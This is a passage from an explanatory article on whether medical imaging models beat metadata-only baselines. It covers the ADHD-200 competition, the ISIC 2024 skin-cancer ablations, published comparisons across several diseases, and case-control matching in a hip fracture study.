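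The other centres mattered more. A program that looked only at the centre and gave whichever answer, ADHD or control, was more common there in training would answer "ADHD" for New York and "control" everywhere else. It would be right for 111 of the 171 test participants, or 64.9%. Always answering "control" would be right for 55.0%, and the best metadata-only model that the Alberta team tried on this two-way task was right for 69.0%. Most of the metadata's advantage over always answering "control" could therefore be obtained from the centre alone. This was partly luck, because New York's participants were split almost evenly in training, while 71% of those in the test set had ADHD.

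As in the two-hospital example, this clue can't distinguish between two children at the same centre. A scan-based model could also have detected it, because every centre used its own scanner and settings.

Patient metadata such as sex and IQ could also help a model within a single centre. According to the organisers, 79% of the training participants with ADHD were male, compared with 53% of the controls, so sex alone gives an AUC of 0.63. They explain that clinics recognise ADHD much more often in boys. The gap therefore partly reflects who gets referred, and a model that relies on it would tend to miss the same girls that clinics do.

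IQ is less like a demographic field than age or sex because it comes from a test, and the child's attention during the test can affect the score. A comment under Yarkoni's first post, *brain-based prediction of ADHD* (2011), apparently by one of the organisers, attributes the lower scores of children with ADHD to inefficient and inconsistent responses on timed tasks. If that is right, the IQ score is partly a measurement of the disorder. Full-scale IQ averaged 114 among controls, 107.5 in the combined type and 104 in the inattentive type, with standard deviations of about 14. Assuming normal distributions, these gaps correspond to AUCs against controls of about 0.64 for the combined type and 0.70 for the inattentive type.

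The IQ fields also reveal the centre. NeuroIMAGE provided no IQ scores for its training participants, Oregon and Washington University gave only an overall score, and Peking used a Chinese version of the test. A team that removed the centre but kept the IQ fields, including the blanks, would still have given its model much of the same information.

### The official result and the objection from Johns Hopkins

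The organisers ruled that the Alberta entry did not fit the intended rules and declared Johns Hopkins the winner. The Child Mind Institute's *Johns Hopkins Team Wins 'ADHD-200 Global Competition'* (2011) praised the winning model for correctly identifying 94% of the controls but acknowledged that it identified only 21% of the ADHD cases. The ruling was consistent with the original call's request for an imaging-based method, but the call had also promised to choose the winner on prediction accuracy.

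The winning team, from Johns Hopkins, had doubts about the ruling. In *SMART thoughts on the ADHD 200 Data Analysis Competition* (Caffo, Eloyan and colleagues, 2011), they called the requirement to use imaging data too vague to disqualify anyone. They were mainly concerned that people would read the result as evidence against brain imaging. They argued that the points were a poor measure of scientific value, because the scoring favoured specificity. A correct answer earned one point, and a diagnosis of ADHD with the wrong type earned half a point.

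The scoring rule favours "control". If a child has ADHD with probability P and the two types are equally likely, answering "control" earns 1 − P points on average. Naming one of the types earns P/2 for the chance that it is right and P/4 for the chance that the child has the other type, or 0.75P in total. Diagnosing ADHD therefore scores higher on average only when P is above 57%. Controls were also in the majority, so a team trying to maximise its score had good reason to diagnose ADHD rarely.

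The winning entry did this. Its published percentages are consistent with 101 correct answers among 107 controls, plus 17 ADHD cases given the right type and 2 given the wrong type, for a total of 119 points. Calling everyone a control would have earned 107 points. Caffo and colleagues had estimated 118 for that strategy because they assumed that 60% of the test participants were controls, but the true share was about 55%. The Alberta entry earned 124 points, well above what the strategy could earn.

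Tests that the Johns Hopkins team ran before submitting show the effect of the scoring more clearly. Eloyan, Muschelli and colleagues (2012), in *Automated diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactive disorder using magnetic resonance imaging*, report what happened when they added scan features to two models that already had age, sex, handedness, IQ and centre:

| Model | Share of points | Specificity | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
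|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, metadata only | 71% | 89% | 44% | 66.5% |
| Random forest, metadata and scans | 75% | 97% | 35% | 66.0% |
| Boosted trees, metadata only | 73% | 71% | 69% | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees, metadata and scans | 78% | 84% | 53% | 68.5% |

Adding the scans earned both models more points, but only because they diagnosed ADHD less often. Their balanced accuracy did not improve. The scans may still have helped the models rank participants, since a change of threshold can hide such a gain. AUCs for the same four models would show whether the scans helped in this way.

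The objection is therefore right about the ranking. A different scoring rule would have favoured other entries, and the organisers note that teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of North Carolina did well on a measure that weighs sensitivity and specificity equally. But the same rule applied to every team, and a scan-based model could exploit it as easily as a metadata-only model. The Johns Hopkins entry also had the same kinds of metadata as Alberta's, including the centre. In effect, the competition compared metadata with metadata plus scans, and produced no evidence that the scans added anything.

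Caffo and colleagues also argued that a measurement can be biologically important without being very useful for prediction. Their example is a drug trial in which 8 of 50 treated patients lose their symptoms, compared with 1 of 50 on placebo. The drug appears to work, yet the best prediction for every patient is still that the symptoms will continue. The Alberta team agreed and gave a similar example using simulated brain activity in two groups of 1,000 people. The difference between the group averages was highly statistically significant, but guesses of a person's group from their activity were right only 56% of the time. This is a good reason to keep studying ADHD with brain scans, but it doesn't make the scans more useful for diagnosis.

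The neuroscientist Russ Poldrack raised the more awkward possibility that successful scan-based models were detecting traces of age, sex and IQ in the scans rather than the disorder. The organisers accepted that this was a serious concern. A reader of Yarkoni's blog proposed checking whether models without sex as an input missed more ADHD in girls and raised more false alarms in boys. Scan-based models may also have been detecting head movement. Eloyan and colleagues suspected that their best-scoring scan feature mostly did this, because it drew on points near the edge of the brain and in the surrounding fluid. Children with ADHD may well move more in a scanner, but fidgeting can be measured without one.

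### Later models trained on the same scans

A later Alberta group, Ghiassian, Greiner and colleagues (2016), claimed to have beaten all earlier results on the data. Their model, described in *Using Functional or Structural Magnetic Resonance Images and Personal Characteristic Data*, combined texture features from structural scans with age, sex, handedness, IQ and centre. It separated ADHD from control with 69.6% accuracy on the 171 test participants. The metadata-only model from four years earlier had reached 69.0% on the same people, which is one fewer correct diagnosis.

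Later studies have reported much higher scores. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* reviews nine deep-learning studies of ADHD, all based on ADHD-200. The best reported an accuracy of around 90% in distinguishing ADHD from controls. These scores are hard to compare with the competition's because the studies used between 349 and 1,167 subjects. ADHD-200 contains only 973 people, so the study with 1,167 probably counted repeat scans as separate subjects. If scans of one person end up in both the training and the test data, a network can score well by recognising the person.

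*A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* examines a program from autism research with a reported accuracy of 0.999 and traces that figure to five ways in which information about the test cases had leaked into training. After all five leaks were closed and whole centres were held out for testing, the AUC was 0.648.

Results for ADHD on held-out centres conflict. *Rhamba* (2026) reports that every version of its model scored below chance at centres it had not trained on. *Information Bottleneck-Guided Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Interpretable Neurodevelopmental Disorder Diagnosis* (2025) leaves out one centre at a time and reports a higher average accuracy than the methods it was compared with. The baseline for such an average is unusually high in these data, because always answering "control" would be right for everyone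 at Pittsburgh and Washington University and would average about 71% over the seven training centres in the table above. An average in the seventies may therefore be little evidence that a model can detect ADHD.

### Skin cancer in total-body photographs

The 2024 competition of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) was far larger, and at first sight its results look like another success for metadata. The images came from a booth whose cameras photograph nearly all of a patient's skin at once. Software finds the lesions, and the organisers supplied each one as a crop showing 15 mm by 15 mm of skin. The task was to pick out the cancers among hundreds of harmless spots on each patient.

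*Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) reports the official results. The main test set held 370,704 lesions from 935 patients, 342 of them malignant: 190 basal cell carcinomas, 99 melanomas and 53 squamous cell carcinomas. Teams submitted code that ran on hidden test images, so they couldn't inspect the test cases or label them by hand. The score was the part of the AUC above 80% sensitivity, which is 0.02 for a random ranking and 0.2 for a perfect one.

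The 2,739 teams could see a provisional ranking on a smaller test set while they worked. Three of the five prizewinners climbed more than 700 places from that ranking to the final one, and the five winning scores differed by less than 0.001. With so few cancers and so many similar models, finishing first rather than fiftieth was largely a matter of chance. The ablation, in which the researchers removed inputs from the winning model, is more informative than the ranking.

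The winning model works in two stages. Three neural networks look at the crop and estimate the probability of cancer or of particular diagnoses. Their outputs then go into sets of decision trees together with the table of other data. Kurtansky and colleagues divided the inputs into four groups:

- the crops;
- measurements of size, colour, border and the like, which the booth's software makes;
- four basic fields, namely age, sex, anatomical site and hospital;
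- patient context, which includes the patient's number of lesions and how each lesion compares with the patient's others.

They retrained the trees on ten combinations and obtained these AUCs:

| Inputs | Without patient context | With patient context |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | 0.922 | 0.923 |
| Crops and four basic fields | 0.937 | 0.948 |
| Measurements | 0.939 | 0.949 |
| Measurements and four basic fields | 0.941 | 0.957 |
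| Crops, measurements and four basic fields | 0.956 | 0.967 |

Removing the crops from the full model lowers the AUC only from 0.967 to 0.957, and the measurements alone reach 0.939, compared with 0.922 for the crops alone. The software computed the measurements from the same photographs that the crops came from, so these results don't show that patient metadata is more useful than images.

The software's measurements may have done better than the networks because the training set had only 393 malignant lesions, very few for a network that must learn for itself which features of a picture matter. A model that uses the measurements has each lesion's size, colour and shape from the start. *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (Hasan and Rifat, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. Its best image network scored 0.152 on the competition's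 measure when trained on real lesions, and 0.163 after about 30,000 artificial pictures of malignant lesions were added.

In the same paper's second ablation, a model given only the original table scored 0.150. Adding features computed from the table raised the score to 0.164, and adding the outputs of the image networks raised it to 0.1755. The table again includes the software's measurements, so 0.150 is not the score of a metadata-only model.

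### What age, sex, anatomical site and hospital added

The four basic fields are most like the metadata in other studies. Adding them to the measurements and patient context raised the AUC from 0.949 to 0.957, a statistically significant increase. Without patient context, adding them to the measurements raised it by only 0.002. Adding them to the crops raised the AUC more, by 0.015 without patient context and 0.025 with it. The gains may have been smaller for the measurements because they already contained some of the same information. The measurements include the type of lighting, which differed between hospitals, and the table that Hasan and Rifat used gives the lesion's coordinates on the body.

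None of the ten combinations used the four fields alone. The ablation therefore has no metadata-only score, and we can't calculate from it how much the photographs add to age, sex, anatomical site and hospital. We also can't tell how much of the 0.008 gain came from the patient metadata and how much from the hospital, because the researchers always added or removed all four fields together. About 78% of the test patients came from hospitals that had also supplied training data, so a model could have used what it had learned about those hospitals. Kurtansky and colleagues warn that the models used hospital labels and would need to be tested again, and perhaps recalibrated, elsewhere.

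Age, sex and hospital are also the same for every lesion on a patient, so they cannot by themselves show which of a patient's 300 moles to examine. They can raise the overall AUC by ranking one patient's lesions above another's, much as the hospital did in the two-hospital example. The competition's second measure, the share of cancers that are among the 15 highest-scoring lesions on each patient, is closer to a doctor's problem. With measurements and patient context, this share was 64.4%, and adding the four fields raised it to 69.5%. The gain must come from the anatomical site, or from the trees using age, sex or hospital to interpret the measurements differently. But without patient context, the four fields lowered the share slightly, from 65.7% to 64.6%, so the evidence that they help within a patient is weak.

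Patient context made a larger difference to the full model, raising its AUC from 0.956 to 0.967. To find 80% of the cancers, a doctor using the model with patient context would have to examine 51 lesions for each cancer found, compared with 73 without it. Dermatologists use the same idea when they look for an "ugly duckling", a mole unlike the patient's others. Comparing a patient's lesions requires measurements of all of them, so most of the benefit of patient context probably comes from the photographs too, though the number of lesions is itself a risk factor.

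### The 99.8% of lesions that nobody biopsied

Doctors had biopsied only 916 of the 370,704 test lesions, and the organisers labelled the rest benign without a laboratory result. That label is reasonable for most of them, since nobody could justify removing hundreds of ordinary spots from every patient, but the lack of biopsies affects what a high AUC means.

A program that only predicted which lesions doctors would biopsy, and did so perfectly, would have an AUC of 0.999 by the formula for yes/no fields, higher than the winner's. All 342 cancers were biopsied, compared with 574 (0.15%) of the 370,362 lesions in the other class. Yet the program couldn't tell a cancer from a harmless lesion that had worried a doctor. As with PAD-UFES-20, a model can score well by learning which lesions worry doctors. Any cancer that the doctors overlooked counts as benign, so a model that found it would lose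 points.

Doctors know a patient's age and where a lesion is when they decide whether to biopsy it, and hospitals may differ in how readily they biopsy. Some of the 0.008 gain from the basic fields may therefore come from predicting which lesions were biopsied rather than which were cancerous.

The rule for including lesions creates another possible clue. The organisers included every suitable lesion wider than 2.5 mm, plus any that a doctor later biopsied. A smaller lesion therefore entered the data only if it was biopsied, and the software's measurements include the diameter. How much this matters depends on how many such lesions there are, which would be easy to count in the public training set.

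Scoring the same ten models on only the 916 biopsied lesions would remove both problems. It would show how well the photographs, the measurements and the four basic fields separate cancers from benign lesions that doctors found suspicious enough to biopsy.

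## Metadata-only rows in published ablation tables

The ablation of the winning ISIC 2024 model had no metadata-only score, but papers on several other diseases report one, usually next to scores for the image alone and for both together. In these papers, adding the image to the metadata raises AUC by 0.02 to 0.28. Much of this spread probably comes from which fields the researchers counted as metadata and how well they trained the metadata-only model.

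### Brain oedema and dementia

The closest result is for brain oedema, a swelling caused by excess fluid. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Edema Classification*, Ansary Ogholbake, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 205 cases with head CT scans. Their best image-only model had an AUC of 0.840, a small network given only metadata had 0.923, and their model combining scans and metadata had 0.941. The combined model classified 179 cases correctly and the metadata-only network 174. If about half the cases had oedema, the AUCs of these two models each have a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the gap between them. Two other ways of combining scans with metadata had AUCs of 0.900 and 0.867, below metadata alone.

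The fields help explain the high metadata-only score. Those the combined model relied on most included next-day blood sodium, glucose on admission, the time between scans, and age. Doctors often treat brain swelling with concentrated saline, which raises blood sodium, so the next-day reading may partly reflect treatment for the condition the model is supposed to detect. The time between scans is process metadata, and a short gap may mean that a doctor was worried. Retraining the metadata-only model on fields known at the time of the first scan would show how much next-day sodium and the time between scans contribute.

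The image-only score may also be too low. The combined model processes scans with a network pretrained on unlabelled images, but none of the four image-only models uses that network. With only 205 cases, such pretraining could make a large difference. The gap between 0.840 and 0.923 is therefore weak evidence that the scans contain less information about oedema than the metadata do.

In *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, Leming and Im (2025) built a metadata-only model to measure how well a model could perform using only shortcuts. It is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it receives the patient's age, sex and ethnicity and the settings of each scan, such as its type and slice thickness. Their main model receives up to 14 brain scans per patient along with age, sex and ethnicity, and its training discourages it from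 using traces of age, sex or scanner settings in the images. On scans from outside the hospital that supplied the training data, the main model's AUC was higher than the random forest's by 0.154 for vascular dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease and 0.275 for Lewy body dementia.

The main model also had age, sex and ethnicity, so these margins approximately measure what the scans add. They are imprecise because the test data included only 9 patients with Pick's disease and 26 with Lewy body dementia. The main model could also combine several scans of a patient, while the forest classified each scan separately.

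In the test data, patients with Lewy body dementia averaged 73 years old and patients without dementia averaged 42. If the researchers had compared these two groups directly, age alone would have had an AUC of about 0.97, by the age formula adjusted for unequal spreads, and no model could have beaten that by 0.275. Either the comparison group was much older than 42 on average or the forest made little use of age. Patients with any kind of dementia averaged 60, so age alone would separate them from patients without dementia with an AUC of about 0.80. The main model's AUCs for the various dementia diagnoses ranged from 0.82 to 0.94, so the scans may have added as little as 0.02 on this broader task, unless the groups had similar ages in the test.

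### Skin lesions, fractures and diabetes

Images did much better than metadata in a collection from private skin clinics in the UK. Islam, Wishart and colleagues, in *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata*, used 79,246 photographs of 39,623 lesions. Metadata alone gave a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 61.1%, compared with 99.7% and 63.2% for images alone. At similar specificity, the metadata-only model therefore missed about one in seven of the lesions it should have flagged, while the image-only model missed almost none. Using both inputs kept sensitivity at 99.7% and raised specificity to 74.5%.

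The metadata-only model used 18 fields, several of them judged by eye. Even with those fields, its AUC was only 0.742. Some of the 11-point gain in specificity may also come from a clinician's examination rather than from facts about the patient.

Other features of the comparison favour the images. Specialists assigned the labels by looking at the lesions, so the photographs contain much of the information behind the labels. The metadata-only scores also come from the team's previous study, which measured how well a model found lesions that specialists considered suspicious. For the image models, Islam and colleagues counted only biopsy-confirmed cancers, which may be easier to recognise than the full range of suspicious lesions. The true gap in sensitivity is probably smaller than the reported 85% against 99.7%, although these biases would have to be large to explain all of it.

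The most informative set of scores comes from *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs*, because its researchers tested the fields in groups. Besides the main radiological observation, they excluded three other fields read off the X-ray: the width of the bone and the size and visibility of the fracture gap. The task was to sort 1,493 X-rays into no fracture, a previous fracture, and new fractures at the near or far end of a bone. F1 here is an average over the four classes:

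| Input | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.517 | 0.139 |
| Age and sex | 0.613 | 0.327 |
| Bone type | 0.687 | 0.440 |
| Age, sex, bone type and side of the body | 0.750 | 0.498 |
| X-ray | 0.833 | 0.573 |
| X-ray and all four fields | 0.849 | 0.605 |

Adding the X-ray to the metadata raises the AUC by 0.099, compared with 0.016 for adding the metadata to the X-ray. Most of the gain from metadata seems to come from bone type. In a separate run, a simple combined model had an F1 of 0.603 with all four metadata fields and 0.576 without bone type, compared with 0.558 for the X-ray alone.

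Bone type probably helps, even though the X-ray already shows it, because the training set of about 900 images was too small for the network to learn to recognize it reliably. When the researchers trained a network to identify the bone as a side task, it assigned the correct type, out of 17, an average probability of only about 0.4 to 0.5. A larger training set might make the bone-type field redundant.

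*A scoping review of artificial intelligence-based methods for diabetes risk prediction* describes a study in which images also added information, this time for predicting type 2 diabetes five years before onset. The AUC was 0.76 with clinical data alone, 0.82 with retinal photographs alone, and 0.85 with both. Some of the 0.82 may come from age and sex, which a network can estimate from a retinal photograph, but if the clinical data already included age and sex, they cannot explain the 0.09 gain from adding the photographs.

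### Bone tumours, where metadata added little

*A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* (Ocak and Çatak, 2026) tests whether metadata improves the classification of 3,746 X-rays as normal, benign tumour or malignant tumour. Adding age, sex, hospital, body region and the direction of the X-ray raised balanced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, to 93.9% (p = 0.81). The comparison used five pairs of scores, and the researchers estimate that it had only about a 6% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The result is consistent with no effect or a small one in either direction.

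There was little room for improvement, partly because of how Ocak and Çatak cropped the images. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the tumours, and the researchers cropped each abnormal X-ray to its box plus a margin. Normal X-rays had no boxes, so the researchers kept the central 70%. A network could learn to tell the two kinds of crop apart, but a new patient would have no box until somebody had found the tumour. Without the boxes, balanced accuracy was about 80.5%, and the number of malignant tumours classified as normal rose from 1 to 21 out of 342. The researchers found that the crops had similar median resolutions in all three classes, but resolution varied much more among normal images. Better views of the tumours and clues from the cropping could both have contributed to the higher score with boxes.

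With whole X-rays, the measured effect of the metadata depends on the test. Models trained with and without metadata had nearly the same balanced accuracy, between 80.4% and 80.6%. But when the researchers took models trained with metadata and shuffled the metadata among patients, balanced accuracy fell by 0.95 points, consistently across 15 models. These models had evidently learned to use the metadata, but they did not necessarily need it, because a model trained without metadata can learn to rely on the X-ray instead.

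Age might also have helped more if the classes had been narrower. The model with cropped images and metadata made 148 errors, 117 of which confused benign and malignant tumours. Patients in these two classes had average ages of 31.9 and 29.7, so the age formula gives an AUC of only 0.53. Doctors find age useful in diagnosing bone tumours because osteosarcoma is most common in the teens and chondrosarcoma in middle age. Putting both in one malignant class largely hides this difference.

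Hinterwimmer, Guenther and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of metadata in multimodal classification of bone tumours*, classified ten types of tumour in 1,785 X-rays from 804 patients. Adding age, sex, the affected bone and the tumour's position along the bone raised accuracy from 62.8% to 64.3%, with a standard deviation of about two points between folds. The paper claims a five-point improvement, but that figure comes from comparing five multimodal models averaged together with a single image model. Averaging several models usually improves accuracy on its own, so 1.5 points is the better estimate of what the metadata contributed.

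### Scores below a constant guess

The metadata-only model of Hinterwimmer and colleagues was right for 18.5% of the X-rays, while always answering "osteochondroma", the most common type, would have been right for about 28%. On HAM10000, Pathirana and colleagues report 11% for metadata alone, compared with about 67% for always answering "nevus". A classifier that has learned to maximise accuracy should do at least as well as a constant guess, even if its inputs are useless, so these low scores reflect how the models were trained more than how useful the metadata is.

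The split in the HAM10000 paper looks sound. Pathirana and colleagues kept images of the same patient or lesion together, and 1,363 of the 2,014 test images (67.7%) show nevi. The more likely cause is that they corrected for class imbalance twice, through both sampling and penalties.

Suppose each correction weights a diagnosis by the inverse of its frequency. The collection has 6,705 nevi and 115 dermatofibromas. The first correction gives all seven diagnoses equal weight. The second then gives dermatofibromas 58 times the weight of nevi (6,705/115). Nevi fall from 67% of the total weight to less than 1%, while the two rarest diagnoses together account for 69%.

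The model did not simply answer "melanoma" every time, because its average F1 would then have been 0.03, and the paper reports 0.10.

Other work on HAM10000 confirms that the three fields are informative. *Deep ensemble learning using a demographic machine learning risk stratifier* (Roge, Ting and colleagues, 2023) used them to distinguish melanomas from benign keratoses, two classes of nearly equal size. The best metadata-only model had an AUC of 0.710. Five image networks averaged 0.813 on their own and 0.878 with the metadata model's risk score added.

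### What a fair comparison needs

The metadata-only model needs a classifier suited to tabular data and as much care as the image model. Roge and colleagues tried nine classifiers on the same three fields, and the AUC ranged from 0.498 to 0.710. Logistic regression reached only 0.560, probably in part because they numbered the anatomical sites from 0 to 13 in alphabetical order. With that coding, a linear model has to assume that risk rises or falls steadily from the abdomen to the upper extremity. A separate yes/no input for each site avoids the problem. Boosted trees and a properly coded logistic regression are a reasonable minimum, and researchers should choose between them on validation data. Roge and colleagues chose their classifier on the test set, which makes 0.710 somewhat optimistic. Reporting the score of a constant guess as well would expose failures like the AUCs of 0.498 and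 0.560.

All images of one patient should be on the same side of the split, which matters as much for metadata as for images. The 2,200 photographs that Roge and colleagues used come from about 1,340 patients, and some show the same lesion more than once. They describe balancing the split by diagnosis but do not mention grouping photographs of the same lesion. Two photographs of one lesion share an age, a sex, an anatomical site and a diagnosis, so a random forest trained on one can partly memorise the answer for the other. Logistic regression is much less able to do this, which may explain some of the forest's lead. The Bangladeshi data have no patient identifiers, so the researchers could group only exact duplicates, and they found four pairs.

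The three models also need the same test cases and labels. The UK skin study shows how hard it is to compare scores across studies, and the HAM10000 result may have a similar problem. The multimodal accuracy of 0.9255 corresponds to 1,864 correct answers out of 2,014. The metadata-only accuracy of 0.1113 does not correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 2,014, so Pathirana and colleagues may have scored that model on different images.

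Differences between models need confidence intervals, preferably from paired comparisons on the same cases. *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, a 2026 study of rotator cuff tears, reports these intervals for many combinations of MRI sequences. Adding metadata to one combination raised the AUC by 0.026 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.064). Adding it to another lowered the AUC by 0.019, with an interval that also excluded zero. Testing only one of these combinations would have given a misleading picture of whether metadata helps.

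Researchers should also check every metadata field for a disguised label. *NeuroNet-AD*, a 2025 model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, receives the Clinical Dementia Rating as metadata. This is a clinician's grading of how severe a patient's dementia is, so a model could use it to predict the diagnosis with little help from the brain scan. A useful test is whether the field would have the same value if nobody had yet read the image, made the diagnosis or started treatment. Bone type passes this test, but a sodium level measured the next day may not. Researchers should also report separate scores for patient metadata and process metadata.

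Finally, the paper should report the added value of the image and check that the combined model uses both inputs well. In the oedema study, one simple combination scored 0.900 against 0.923 for metadata alone, so the scan's added value was −0.023. Adding a scan cannot remove the information in the metadata, so a negative value points to a problem with training. One safeguard is to add the image model's prediction to the metadata classifier as an extra column, which the classifier can give little or no weight if it is useless.

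### The scores by disease and type of field

The table uses AUC except where it shows percentages. The percentages are plain accuracy, apart from the last row, which is balanced accuracy.

| Task and source | Fields | Data | Metadata only | Image only | Both | Added by the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain oedema, Ansary Ogholbake and colleagues | age, blood tests, scan timing and others | 205 cases | 0.923 | 0.840 | 0.941 | 0.018 |
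| Fractures, the Bangladeshi fracture study | age, sex, bone, side | 1,493 images | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.099 |
| Melanoma or benign keratosis, Roge and colleagues | age, sex, anatomical site | 2,200 images | 0.710 | 0.813 | 0.878 | 0.168 |
| Suspicious skin lesions, Islam and colleagues | 18 fields, several judged by eye | 79,246 images | 0.742 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.180 |
| Three dementias, Leming and Im | age, sex, ethnicity, scan settings | 93 test patients with these diseases | – | – | – | 0.154 to 0.275 |
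| Ten bone tumours, Hinterwimmer and colleagues | age, sex, bone, position along it | 1,785 images | 18.5% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 45.8 points |
| Seven skin diagnoses, Pathirana and colleagues | age, sex, anatomical site | 10,015 images | 11.1% | 88.6% | 92.6% | 81.4 points |
| Normal, benign or malignant bone, Ocak and Çatak | age, sex, hospital, body region, view | 3,746 images | – | 93.8% | 93.9% | – |

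For the UK skin lesions, the image scores are for photographs taken through a dermatoscope.

For skin lesions and fractures, the image clearly carries information that the metadata lack. The amounts are uncertain, but no plausible correction for the flaws above would bring them to zero. The same is probably true for the three dementias, though the margins of error are wide. Results were also better with the image for bone tumours and the seven skin diagnoses, but the gains of 46 and 81 points greatly overstate what the image adds, because the metadata-only models were so poor. Only the brain oedema results are nearly tied, and they come from the smallest dataset.

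The type of field seems to matter more than the number. Age and sex alone had an AUC of 0.61 for fractures. Models that also used the body site or the bone had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.75. A skin lesion model with 18 fields, some judged by eye, did no better. The only AUC above 0.9 came from a model that included later blood tests and scan timing. The ADHD competition fits this pattern, since its metadata-only winner used the research centre and IQ scores as well as demographics. If a metadata-only model scores about as well as a good image model, the first fields to check are therefore those that staff recorded during diagnosis or treatment.

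We cannot tell from these papers how often near-ties occur. Most of them propose a way of combining images with metadata, which is easier to publish if the combination beats both inputs. Researchers who find that metadata alone do just as well may drop the row or the project. Researchers also have little incentive to tune a metadata-only model that competes with their own. Both habits would make near-ties look rarer than they are. But a near-tie is surprising and may attract more attention than another win for the image, which would make near-ties look more common. A less selective estimate would be easy to obtain, because HAM10000 and both the fracture and the three-class bone tumour collections are public, and boosted trees can learn from a handful of fields in seconds.

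## Matched test sets: does the image model still work?

A strong metadata-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but an image model uses it only if the images contain the same information and the model has learned to rely on it. Researchers have tested both conditions. They have tested the second mainly by evaluating image models on diseased and healthy patients with similar metadata.

### What the pixels reveal

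The networks in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) estimated age from photographs of the back of the eye with an average error of 3.26 years, and recognised sex with an AUC of 0.97. Their training data came from 284,335 patients, but far fewer are enough. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) used four photographs from each of 3,000 people in Qatar, and their networks had an average error of 2.78 years for age and the same AUC for sex.

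Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. For Black patients, the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99, and at least 0.96 on X-rays from collections not used in training. Body build did not explain this, since body mass index alone had an AUC of at most 0.55. The researchers then froze a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features, which gave an AUC of 0.86. Training for diagnosis had therefore left a good deal of information about race in the features, although the original disease output may not have used it.

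Models can also predict metadata from other kinds of image, though less uniformly. The network in *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* predicted sex with an AUC of 1.00 in the UK Biobank, a large research collection, but only 0.83 to 0.93 in three other groups. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), models predicted patients' age group from microscope slides of breast tissue with an AUC of 0.88, and race with an AUC of 0.75.

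Image models can predict process metadata as well as they predict a diagnosis. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Their models distinguished the two most common scanners with an AUC of 1.00 and the two most common manufacturers with an AUC of 0.98. They also predicted from the X-ray whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.78 for predicting a fracture.

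### The hip fracture study from New York

Badgeley and colleagues then asked where the 0.78 came from. They had 23,557 X-rays from inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients. Software that read the radiologists' reports labeled about 3% of the X-rays as showing a fracture. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. They condensed these to ten and fitted a logistic model to predict fractures.

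They also trained models on two sets of metadata, patient data and process data. The patient data were age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The process data included the department, the scanner, the order priority and the date, but nothing that staff recorded after taking the X-ray.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.78 |
| Patient data | 0.79 |
| Process data | 0.89 |
| Patient and process data | 0.87 |
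| X-ray and patient data | 0.86 |
| X-ray, patient and process data | 0.91 |

Process data on how the hospital had handled a patient thus predicted fractures much better than this network did from the X-ray. Adding the X-ray to the process data did not improve the predictions (p = 0.97).

Adding the X-ray to a model that already had both patient and process data raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. That gain is hard to interpret, because process data alone gave 0.89, and extra fields cannot remove information. Part of the gain may therefore make up for a badly fitted baseline. The department was also missing from the records for about a third of the X-rays, and the image may have supplied some of the information the records lacked. The X-ray may still have contributed some information about the fracture itself.

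### Matching each fracture with a similar patient

To find out whether the image model recognised fractures, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set and left the model alone. Their method, case-control matching, comes from epidemiology and works as follows:

1. Keep all 207 test X-rays that show a fracture. These are the cases.
2. Measure how much each case differs from each X-ray without a fracture, using only the recorded fields. For a number such as age, the difference is the gap divided by the full range of ages. For a category such as sex, it is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they do not. The average over all fields is Gower's distance.
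3. For each case in turn, take the closest X-ray without a fracture as its control, and remove that control from the pool.
4. Run the image model, without retraining it, on the cases and their controls.

Suppose the case is a woman of 80 and ages in the data span 100 years. A woman of 75 is at a distance of (0.05 + 0)/2 = 0.025 from her and a man of 80 is at (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the 75-year-old woman becomes the control. Once every case has a close control, a model that relied on the metadata fields will get almost no help from them in predicting who has a fracture.

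Discarding most of the healthy patients could by itself change the result, so the researchers also drew controls at random. The counts below come from the study's preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018).

| How the controls were chosen | AUC | Fractures flagged | False alarms among controls |
|---|---|---|---|
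| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 (23%) |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Matched on all patient data | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Matched on patient and process data | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 (63%) |

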